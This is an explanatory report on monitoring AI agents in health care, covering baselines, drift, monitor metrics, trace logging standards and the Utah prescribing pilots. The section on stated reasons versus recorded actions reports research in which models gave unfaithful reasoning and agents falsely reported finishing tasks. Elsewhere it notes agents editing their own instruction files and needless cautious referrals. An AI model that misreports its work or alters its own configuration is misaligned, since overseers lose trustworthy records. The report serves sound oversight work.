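# Detecting unusual behaviour by AI agents deployed in health and social care

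## AI agents in care and what a monitor looks for

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling other software, with some freedom over which steps to take. A language model is software that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. Hospitals, clinics and care services use agents to book appointments, prepare documents, search records and telephone patients, and in a few places to renew or write prescriptions. Monitoring an agent in use means comparing what it does with a description of expected behaviour, called the baseline, and alerting a person to the differences that matter. The software or procedure that makes the comparison is called the monitor. Monitoring is hard in care because the right action depends on the patient, so a very rare step may be necessary and a routine one may be a mistake.

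Older kinds of medical AI give a monitor less to watch than agents do. A risk score takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns one number, such as the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A chatbot takes a question and returns text. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and some of its steps change things outside it, such as moving an appointment or adding an order to a record.

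*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: uses intermediate results to steer later operations, calls external tools or databases, keeps a memory of the task from step to step, or divides the work among several modules. It excludes static prediction and single-turn question answering, so a general-purpose model that answers a medical question is not an agent, but it becomes part of one when it works inside software that plans steps and calls tools. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, also classifies systems by what they do, whether or not their makers call them "agents", a term the field uses inconsistently.

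Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe how the object of study has grown from one model with one output to a sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions. An agent can reach a sensible final answer after opening the wrong patient's record, and a monitor can detect this error only by checking the steps.

### What agents do in care in 2026

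Most of the work AI agents do in care is administrative. By early 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, was using an agent to sort every incoming IT ticket, more than 150,000 in five months. Its call-centre agents cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had early success using agents for administrative workflows, documentation support and billing codes, but Eric Shelley, one of its vice presidents, said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but was not yet extending them to other departments.

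AI has spread furthest in documentation. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a poll of executives at 120 US health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. In the poll, 68% used AI for clinical notes, 36% for draft replies to patients, 36% for coding and 25% for administrative chatbots. These figures cover AI tools of any kind, not just agents. A program that turns a recorded visit into one draft for a doctor to sign would fail Xu and colleagues' test.

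Fewer agents review records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* describes two agents at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey. One finds current policies for nurses in neonatal intensive care, and the other analyses trends in laboratory values and makes recommendations for preventive care. Other agents telephone patients. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* is a retrospective study of one that serves older adults. In a randomised trial of automated follow-up for heart disease, *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, only 2,720 of 5,498 AI voice calls connected. For an agent like that, calls that reach nobody are as normal as conversations, and a baseline has to allow for both.

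Estimates of how many organisations use agents vary widely between surveys. At the end of 2025 the research firm KLAS found only one user among the organisations it interviewed, according to HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025). Less than a year later, in Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7% of 182 hospitals, medical groups and health plans reported at least one live agentic workflow. Use has probably grown, but growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Black Book chose its panel and warns that the findings are not national adoption rates.

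Agents have come closest to making clinical decisions in prescription work. The clearest public record of this comes from Utah, where the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against companies running approved pilots. The first pilot, with Doctronic, began in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the system as an autonomous agent. It renews prescriptions for about 190 common maintenance drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

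A second company, Nolla Health, went further on 5 October 2026, when its app began issuing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they have gone out, and then spot-checks at least 10% once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that to move to the next phase, the company needs 95% agreement between its AI and the reviewing physicians, and no missed "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should have gone straight to a physician. In the last phase, physicians may never read up to nine in ten prescriptions, so other ways of detecting unusual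 cases matter much more.

### A request to renew a prescription

Suppose a woman of 67 with type 2 diabetes writes to her clinic for another 90 days of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so their condition bears on whether the dose is still safe. The clinic, which is invented, has an agent for such requests and a protocol for it to follow. The agent may draft a renewal if the record holds a kidney result less than twelve months old with a filtration rate (an estimate, in millilitres a minute, of how much blood the kidneys filter) of 45 or more. It must refer every other request to a clinician. The agent does four things:

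1. It reads her medication list, which shows metformin as active, last dispensed 84 days ago.
2. It reads her latest kidney result, a filtration rate of 62 from seven weeks ago.
3. It looks up the renewal protocol for metformin.
4. It drafts the renewal and puts it in the queue for a clinician to sign.

Each of these is a tool call, a request by the agent to other software. The whole sequence, from her message to the finished draft, is a run, and the ordered record of the run, with its tool calls, inputs and results, is the trace. If the second call had returned 38, the fourth would have been a referral, and the run would have been just as normal. The order was not fixed in advance, so another run might open the protocol first or read something that this one did not.

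Whether the draft is right depends on the patient context, meaning the facts about the patient, the setting and the request that determine which action is appropriate. Four tool calls capture only some of these facts. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full health record with the dispensing history that Doctronic can obtain. The full record may show new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a bad reaction after a single dose. It may also include a discharge summary showing that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. The memorandum adds that clinicians are often no better informed, since those providing cover in ordinary primary care work through queues of refill requests with limited review of recent results. A baseline that copies what clinicians usually do may also copy this limited review.

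Some of the context exists only if somebody asks the patient for it. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the Utah office proposed that every renewal begin with questions about bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned procedures, and that any "yes" go to a physician. An apixaban run with no questions would therefore be alarming, even though the metformin run above has none and is fine.

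### Deviation, error, harm and drift

A deviation is a difference between observed behaviour and the baseline. An error is an action that is wrong given the patient's circumstances. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose the same woman left hospital five days before she wrote. The hospital stopped her metformin after a sudden fall in kidney function, but the clinic's medication list still shows the drug as active, with only a note of the admission beside it, and the newest kidney result on file is still the 62. In one run, the agent follows up the note with a fifth tool call to open the discharge summary, then refers the request. This is correct care, but it deviates from the usual pattern twice, with an extra call and a referral despite a good kidney result. In another run, the agent makes the usual four calls and drafts the renewal. The trace matches those of many good runs and the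 draft satisfies the protocol, but the patient is about to get a drug that her hospital stopped. A monitor that only compares traces with the usual pattern will flag the first run and pass the second.

Sometimes the missing fact is not in any record. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the Doctronic system cannot (Drug Topics, 2026). If the patient's pressure has dropped too low, the trace may still look normal.

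Harm is a separate matter from whether the agent acted correctly. The wrong metformin draft injures nobody if the clinician refuses to sign it, and a patient can react badly to a renewal that was entirely proper. Harm is also rare and shows up late, so it is a poor signal for a monitor to wait for. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did have Doctronic's analyses of the cases in which the system and its supervising clinicians disagreed, with ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A monitor can learn from such disagreements before anyone is hurt.

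An AI agent can also err by being too cautious. In the first five months of Utah's prescribing pilot, the system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians judged 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. A needless referral usually means a longer wait for the patient, and the state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system.

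The same figures show that doctors can disagree about what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare noted that reviewing physicians wanted more information in 9% of the proposed renewals, but that a second physician who looked at those cases usually disagreed with the first. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the percentages are rough. Still, if two doctors can't agree on whether a renewal was sound, a monitor's score will depend partly on which doctor judged the cases.

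Some changes don't show up in any single run. Suppose the clinic's agent referred 28 of every 100 requests in spring and 40 in autumn. Each referral, read alone, may be defensible. A lasting change of this sort across many runs is called drift. When one run looks odd, somebody can open the trace and check whether that patient got the right care, but drift only appears in counts over weeks or months. The cause could be a new version of the model, an edited protocol, or a change in case mix, the make-up of the group of patients the agent handles. For example, a clinic that takes over a kidney unit's patients should expect more referrals.

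Drift can also be deliberate. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knows where the system was too cautious. If that works, the share of renewals will rise above 72%, and a monitor with a 72% baseline should detect the change even though nothing has gone wrong. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical agents and found no working way to detect and correct drift in about 98% of them, so whoever runs the agent usually has to monitor for it.

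### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the clinic's monitor has processed 1,000 runs, and clinicians then go through all of them by hand and decide that 20 were real problems. The counts, invented like the clinic, might be these:

| | Real problem | Acceptable run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real problems, 16 of 65, or about 25%. So even with a false alarm rate of 5%, about three in four of the runs flagged for review are acceptable. The run in which the agent opened the discharge summary would be one of these 49 false alarms. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a monitor that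 never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

Precision depends on how common real problems are. Write p for the share of runs that are real problems, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

If a monitor flags 80% of problem runs (s) and 5% of normal runs (f), its precision is 25% when 20 runs in 1,000 are problems, but only about 3% when 2 in 1,000 are. In a test where half the runs are problems, the same monitor's precision is 94%. A hospital can therefore infer very little about the alerts it would get from a precision figure unless it also knows the share of problem runs in the test.

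F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the table, it is 0.38. Like precision, F1 changes with the share of problem runs. It also weights precision and sensitivity equally, which is odd when missing a dangerous prescription is far worse than an unnecessary review of a good one.

AUC, the area under the curve, applies to monitors that give each run a score and flag the runs above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that scores runs at random. AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen problem run scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Because AUC does not depend on how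 common problems are, it is useful for comparing methods but does not measure workload. The monitor in the table could have the same AUC in the clinic, where 3% of its alerts are real, and in the test, where 94% are.

Researchers also use these measures to grade the agents themselves, which can cause confusion. Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents report accuracy, AUC or F1 on the agent's own task, and that fewer examine whether the agent chose the right tools or recovered from its mistakes. An F1 of 0.9 in such a study describes the agent's answers and doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught the wrong ones.

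## Recording what the agent did

A monitor can only check recorded behaviour. Records of an AI agent can come from the agent's own software, a gateway that carries its traffic to models and tools, and the audit log of the health record. These sources capture different things, and different people control them.

### Inside the agent's software

The agent's own software can keep the fullest record, because everything the agent receives and sends passes through it. The developer adds code that writes a log entry for each call to a model or tool, including retries and errors. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes a prototype with this kind of logging, CareConnect, which patients use to chat, manage appointments and see test results. CareConnect gives requests a correlation ID, which links related log entries, and reports how often the agent calls each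 tool and how often calls fail.

Some agents write their own log as part of the task. In *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support*, Rezaee and Boccagno (2026) tested an agent that adjusts bedtime reminders, using one author's own data. The agent ran eight times in a week and each time saved the data it had reviewed, its decision and reasons, any changes and any errors. In one run it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk, and in the other seven it chose to change nothing. The saved records helped to distinguish those seven runs from runs that had failed. The clinic needs to make the same distinction for its renewal agent, because a missing draft could mean a referral or a crash.

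The weakness of this kind of record is that the people who build or configure the agent decide what goes into it. In the sleep system, anyone who can edit the agent's instruction file can change what it logs. A bug that skips an entry also leaves no sign in the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). Cryptographic signatures can protect integrity with little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it runs and producing a tamper-evident record adds less than ten milliseconds. But to test completeness, somebody has to compare the agent's log with one that the agent does not write.

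### At a gateway

Stanford Health Care runs its own gateway for ChatEHR, a tool that lets staff ask questions about a patient's record, and for other applications on the same platform. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), all traffic to language models passes through this gateway, a server that chooses a model for each query, converts calls to different vendors' models into one format, and logs them. The hospital controls the log, and developers don't have to write logging code for each new application.

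Stanford's gateway handles the calls to models. Patient data comes through a separate service, and another service manages the connection to the health record and keeps its own logs. An investigator would probably need logs from more than one of these systems to reconstruct one ChatEHR answer in full.

Some gateways record much less. The hospital in *EHR-MCP* (2025) put a shared proxy in front of its language models to manage users and track usage and cost in tokens, the small units of text that models process. A reviewer could use token counts to detect that an agent's workload had suddenly tripled, but not to find out whose records it had opened.

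If tool calls also go through the gateway, its log can record most of a run. All four calls in the metformin example would appear there with their inputs and results. One detection method, TraceAegis, needs only gateway logs. The log does not record anything that bypasses the gateway, such as a tool the agent calls directly or a calculation in the agent's own code, or what people do afterwards, including whether a clinician signed the draft.

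### In the health record's audit log

Health record systems keep audit logs of who opened or changed what. Many of these systems exchange data using FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7 whose format for an audit entry is called AuditEvent. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, an entry covers who did what, where, when and why. The hospital and the supplier of its record system normally control this log, so it is a good check on the agent's own account of what it did. But it doesn't cover steps outside the record. If the clinic keeps its metformin protocol on an internal website, the log won't show the agent looking it up.

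HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event write its own entry, so when an agent reads a kidney result, the event may be recorded twice, once by the agent's application and once by the server that supplied the result. HL7 points out that a missing entry, or two entries that conflict, can indicate a security problem. Such mismatches can also reveal ordinary faults. For example, if the agent's log contains a fresh kidney result but the record's audit log doesn't show the agent reading one, the agent may have reused an old copy.

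### What a trace should contain

Combined, the records of the metformin run might look like this, with invented times and numbers:

| Time | Event | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Run 2041 starts | Request for 90 days of metformin | Accepted |
| 09:14:03 | Read medication list | Patient 4417 | Metformin active, last dispensed 84 days ago |
| 09:14:05 | Read latest kidney result | Patient 4417 | Filtration rate 62, seven weeks old |
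| 09:14:06 | Look up protocol | Metformin renewal | Version 5: rate of 45 or more, under 12 months old |
| 09:14:09 | Draft renewal | Metformin, 90 days | Draft 881 in queue |
| 11:40:31 | Clinician's decision | Draft 881 | Signed without changes |

A header would add the facts that stay the same throughout the run: the agent, the model and prompt versions, and the clinician the agent was working for. The last row comes from the health record and dates from more than two hours after the agent finished. A monitor can use it only if the draft number links it to run 2041.

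Two standards, OpenTelemetry and FHIR, have names for most of this information. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software of all kinds. It calls the record of one timed operation a span, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover AI. FHIR has the AuditEvent record and the Provenance record, which describes how a piece of data came to exist.

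| Field | OpenTelemetry | FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | `gen_ai.agent.id`, with name and version | `AuditEvent.agent.who`, pointing to a Device |
| Model and prompt version | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model`; prompt text is optional | Version of the Device; prompt linked from Provenance |
| Person on whose behalf it acted | None for tool calls | Another `AuditEvent.agent` entry, marked `requestor` |
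| Patient | None for tool calls | `AuditEvent.patient` |
| Tool inputs and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, both optional | `AuditEvent.entity`, with the request but not the search results |
| Time | Start and end of the span | `AuditEvent.occurred` and `AuditEvent.recorded` |
| Outcome | `error.type` | `AuditEvent.outcome` |
| Human override | None for tool calls | Provenance can name the person who verified the data |

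FHIR uses "agent" for anyone or anything that took part in an event, so a single AuditEvent can list both the clinic's software and the clinician. OpenTelemetry's tool-call fields don't include the patient or the clinician, so the clinic would have to add both.

The outcome fields in both standards record only technical success. If the agent drafts a metformin prescription for the woman whose hospital has just taken her off the drug, the call succeeds and the log shows no error.

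Model names in logs can also be misleading. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the one that answered, and it warns that the logged provider name may be wrong when one company's service passes requests to another's models. Zhao would also record the versions of the tool definitions and of controls such as the approval step. A changed tool can alter what an agent does even when the model is the same.

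HL7 advises against copying search results into an AuditEvent, because the data is already in the health record and repeating the search will find it. But a repeated search returns the current data, which may have changed since the run. If the laboratory corrects the woman's result from 62 to 38 after the run, a draft that was sound when written will look unsafe. HL7 recommends that a reference to a single item identify its exact version, which avoids this problem. The record can also differ from what the agent received during the run itself. The tools in *EHR-MCP* read from a data warehouse that copies the health record once a day, so that morning's result may be in the record but not in the data the agent received.

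Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, suggest testing a log by replaying its inputs through the same version of the system and checking that it makes the same decision. Their systems are learning algorithms that decide when to send people health prompts by phone. They warn that if a device short of storage keeps only part of the log, nobody can reconstruct the system's behaviour exactly. Replaying a language model is harder because the same input can produce different outputs. The clinic is safer storing what the agent received and did than relying on a rerun.

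Provenance is the best place in FHIR to show that a person checked the AI's work. A draft guide, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires a label on all data that AI has produced or changed. The label doesn't show how much the AI did or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An optional Provenance record can add the AI system and its version, the prompt, the input data and the human reviewer. According to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the engineer Malte Sussdorff has this working in two German practices with about ten doctors, where a doctor approves each suggestion before the system saves it with a Provenance record. At first he used only the optional Provenance and left out the mandatory label. Rejected drafts need a separate log, because they may never become saved prescriptions with Provenance records.

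Neither standard is final. The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). HL7 has put its AI guide to a ballot but has not published an official version, and the AuditEvent fields above come from a ballot draft of FHIR's sixth release. Logs from different vendors may therefore use different names for the same thing for some time.

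### Agents that use a clinician's login

Many agents work through the account of the person who started them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. A clinic with such logs can't count the agent's actions separately or build a baseline for them, and a nurse may have to account for 300 records that an agent opened overnight under her name. Tying an agent to a user's permissions is still useful because it can stop the agent from reading anything the user may not. ChatEHR's interface, for example, takes on the credentials of the staff member using it. When an agent works this way, the log needs to name both the agent and the user.

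Delegated credentials carry one identifier for the person and another for the agent, so the system that checks access can log who authorised an action and what performed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the agent's identifier point to an individual copy, not only to a type of agent or a model. If the clinic runs three copies of its renewal agent under one identifier and one copy has an outdated protocol, the log won't show which copy is at fault.

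### Vendor agents and agents nobody approved

When a vendor runs an agent on its own servers, the hospital may receive little more than the finished draft. The health record's audit log still shows which data the vendor's account read, but only the vendor has the prompt, the model version and the agent's intermediate steps. Stanford HAI describes a plan for vendors to use the hospital's platform for language models and data connections. Identifiable patient data would then stay inside the organisation, and the vendors' model calls would go through the gateway that logs other users' calls. A hospital without such a platform depends on the vendor to supply traces, so it should ask for them in the contract.

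Unapproved agents may leave no record. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy at health organisations, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security. The question covered AI tools of any kind, so the result does not measure how common unapproved agents are.

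In 2024 a transcription agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An agent that listens to a meeting doesn't need to open a health record or use the hospital's gateway, so it would not appear in the logs of either. To find such agents, a hospital has to check other sources, such as meeting invitations, lists of connected applications and outgoing network traffic.

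### Logs that do not join up

Even when every system keeps a log, it may be impossible to tell which entries belong together. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log records a permission, the authorisation server's log shows that a person granted it, and the mail gateway's log shows delivery four seconds later with the same attachment. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation in its chat window and the server has no matching permission, which disproves the firm's statement. For a third, the agent's log has no correlation ID to link it to the other logs, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether anyone approved the email.

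The clinic could make the same mistake with prescriptions by treating a click on "approve" in the agent's window as a signature in the health record. Checking that a clinician signs every renewal requires the logs from both systems and a number that links their entries. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but as Zhao notes, it does not specify which records are needed to check a particular claim.

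A correlation ID may not be enough if an agent works on several jobs at once. Mishra and Sharad (2026) study delegations, meaning the authority that a person or service gives an agent for a piece of work. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, they prove that if log entries don't name the delegation, the same log can fit two different ways of matching actions to delegations. The paper's example doesn't show this, because its two groupings contain the same three actions, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.

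Suppose a doctor asks the agent to renew a patient's metformin while a manager asks it to check the kidney results of everyone on the drug. The agent reads the patient's result twice, once for each task. Unless the log records which task each reading served, nobody could prove which one the renewal relied on.

Mishra and Sharad argue that session numbers only partly solve this, because retries can spread one delegation over several sessions, and an agent may hand part of the work to another agent, which starts its own session. They propose a gateway that labels every tool call with the delegation's identifier and tracks handovers. The gateway sorts actions into basic types such as read, write and share, and does not need to read prompts or patient data. The resulting record shows what an agent did and on whose authority, but not whether it should have done it.

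### Agents whose configurations have diverged

Copies of an agent that start out the same can become different. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, found that nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company ran different versions of the underlying software and had inconsistent security controls. Each agent can also edit the text files that hold its operating instructions, so a prompt version recorded at launch may no longer be accurate. It is safer to record a fingerprint of the instructions at the start of every run.

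Configuration differences make pooled figures hard to interpret. Suppose nine clinics each run a copy of the renewal agent, and each copy handles the same number of requests and refers 28% of them to a clinician. If a faulty update raises one copy's referral rate to 55%, the average across all nine rises only to 31%, which a monitor could easily mistake for chance. The jump in that copy's rate is obvious if the trace identifies the copy and its configuration.

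### Stated reasons and recorded actions

Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. This text is weaker evidence of what an agent did than a record of its tool calls. For example, the agent might write that it checked for recent hospital stays before drafting the woman's metformin prescription, but the trace contains no call that opened her discharge summary. If the trace is complete, the agent did not make the check.

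Research on language models supports this caution. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 20% of the time. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that how closely stated reasoning matches the real process depends on the model and the task, so a good result with one agent may not hold for another. Agents can also misreport their actions. Maiti cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) treats this mismatch between stated and actual behaviour as a separate problem, and tests for it by comparing agents' actions with the procedures users told them to follow.

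By contrast, the agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) carried out the decisions they stated. They failed earlier, when they drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The study also found that the measured rate of mismatch could change tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, so any single figure for unfaithful reasoning needs careful interpretation.

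The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide where to look. *Mind the GAP* uses it to find cases in which a model mentions a risk but still makes a forbidden tool call. Links to evidence are easier to check than stated reasons. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke Health that answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source. A reader can open the source to check whether it supports the claim, but the links don't show what the tool overlooked.

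Recorded actions are also limited as evidence. A recorded call that returned a filtration rate of 62 shows that the agent received the number, but not whether the number affected the draft.

### Patient data in the logs

A trace detailed enough to judge a prescription also copies part of the patient's record. OpenTelemetry marks tool inputs and results as potentially sensitive and makes recording them optional. By default, it also leaves out prompts and model outputs. Omitting this content protects patients but can deprive a monitor of information it needs. Without it, the log of the metformin run shows that the agent read a kidney result and drafted a renewal, but not whether the draft was based on a rate of 38 or 62.

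For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. The hospital can then let a monitor count calls and errors without access to clinical details, and reserve those details for the few people who investigate alerts. The clinic could also log less detail, for example by recording whether the kidney result met the protocol's limit instead of the number itself. This would be enough to check the protocol, but not to notice that a patient's kidney function had fallen from 90 to 46 in a month.

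A log can reveal sensitive information about patients even if it leaves out the contents of their records. An entry showing that an agent looked up HIV treatment for a named patient suggests, without any test result, that the patient has HIV. HL7 regards audit records as very sensitive and expects tight limits on who can read them.

Records can be anonymised for some purposes. In the two German practices, software replaces identifying details before the text reaches the language model, which should also keep them out of the model provider's logs. At Stanford, researchers study anonymised ChatEHR logs to learn how staff use the tool and where it falls short. Anonymised logs can also show drift, but they are not enough for an urgent alert. If the agent renews a drug that the hospital had stopped, the person who discovers this needs to know which patient to call.

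## Defining normal behaviour when every patient is different

A trace shows what an agent did for one patient. To detect whether that was unusual, a monitor must compare it with what normally happens for similar patients. The frequency of an action across all the agent's patients, P(action), is easy to calculate but a poor guide to any single case.

Suppose a renewal agent at a large clinic refers 10% of its general patients and 40% of its transplant patients to a clinician. Transplant patients often take drugs that interact with many others. The table shows invented numbers for the agent over three months.

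| Month | General patients referred | Transplant patients referred | Overall referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 13% |
| April | 70 of 700 (10%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 19% |
| May | 120 of 900 (13.3%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 13% |

Between March and April the overall rate rises from 13% to 19% because the clinic has taken on more transplant patients. The agent treats each kind of patient as before. In May the mix of patients and the overall rate both return to what they were in March, but the agent now gives a routine renewal to 30 transplant patients whom it would have referred in March. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate raises a false alarm in April and misses the dangerous change in May.

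This happens because the overall rate is a weighted average:

P(referral) = P(referral | general) · P(general) + P(referral | transplant) · P(transplant)

The bar means "given", so P(referral | transplant) is the probability of a referral for a transplant patient. The overall referral rate for March is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.13. This rate can change because the agent has changed or because the patients have, and two changes in the agent can cancel each other out. Counting transplant patients separately makes the problem in May obvious. At a true rate of 40%, 100 of them would produce about 40 referrals, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 10 referrals is six standard deviations below the expected number. Statisticians can also adjust the overall trend for case mix, which helps to detect drift.

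Whether an action is normal depends on the task as well as the patient. A booking agent should cancel an appointment when the patient asks, but the same tool call in the middle of a metformin renewal would be alarming. The monitor should therefore estimate the probability of an action given both the patient's context and the task, or P(action | patient context, task).

### What belongs in the context

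In the earlier example, a woman asked her clinic for more metformin five days after her hospital had stopped it. Suppose the clinic's staff handled 1,000 metformin renewals last year, 20 of them for patients who had recently left hospital. Staff opened the discharge summary for 18 of those 20 patients and for 10 of the other 980. They opened it in only 2.8% of all renewals, so an agent that opens it looks unusual and one that doesn't looks normal. But for recently discharged patients like her they opened it 90% of the time, so opening it is normal, and an agent that drafts her renewal without doing so should be flagged.

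This works only if the monitor has data on the hospital stay, which should come from the health record, not from the agent's trace. If the monitor relied on the trace, an agent that never looked for hospital stays would appear to have no patients who had been in hospital. The monitor also has to judge the agent against the record as it stood when the agent acted. A kidney result that arrives the day after a renewal can show that the patient is in danger, but not that the agent made a mistake the day before.

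Some facts, like the blood pressure of a patient who renews her lisinopril from home, can't be part of the context because nobody has recorded them. A monitor can only check whether the agent asked for them.

### Four baselines

A baseline can come from the agent's past behaviour, clinicians' practice, written protocols or the task the agent was authorised to do. Hospitals will probably need more than one of these, because they fail in different circumstances.

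The agent's own past is the easiest baseline to obtain, since the traces already exist and no expert has to interpret them. It detects change well, such as the fall in transplant referrals in May. But anything the agent has done wrong from the start is part of the baseline. Hospital warning software has the same problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital's search for faulty alerts among those that interrupt its staff. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode eight of these 95% of the time on average, but the hospital classed them as "stable" because their trend was flat, and a monitor that compared them only with their own past would have found nothing unusual.

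The problem may be worse for agents than for people. Outlier detection depends on errors being rare. Different clinicians tend to make different mistakes, so one doctor's mistake often stands out from colleagues' work. But a single agent can make the same mistake for every patient of a certain kind, and the mistake then looks normal when compared with the agent's own history.

Clinicians' practice is a separate source of evidence, so it can expose an error that the agent always makes, and hospitals have years of it on file. However, clinicians disagree with one another and can share bad habits, such as the limited review of refill requests that the Utah office described. Their records also differ from an agent's, because a doctor may read the medication list, the latest results and a note about an admission on one screen, where an agent makes three tool calls. Past practice is therefore a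 better baseline for the final decision to renew or refer than for the steps before it. An agent that is more careful than the clinicians will also deviate from this baseline.

A written protocol is available from the first day and gives a clear reason for each alert, but it works poorly for patients who are exceptions. The woman's filtration rate of 62 satisfies the clinic's metformin protocol even though her kidneys have since failed. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, add that rules take experts a long time to write and cover only some possible problems, and that hospitals sometimes switch rules off because they cause too many false alarms. Rules also go out of date. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, point out that detailed rules about who may open which record are hard to maintain in a hospital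 where trainee doctors and students can change departments every week. Software can also learn workflow rules from past runs, but those runs may contain the agent's errors.

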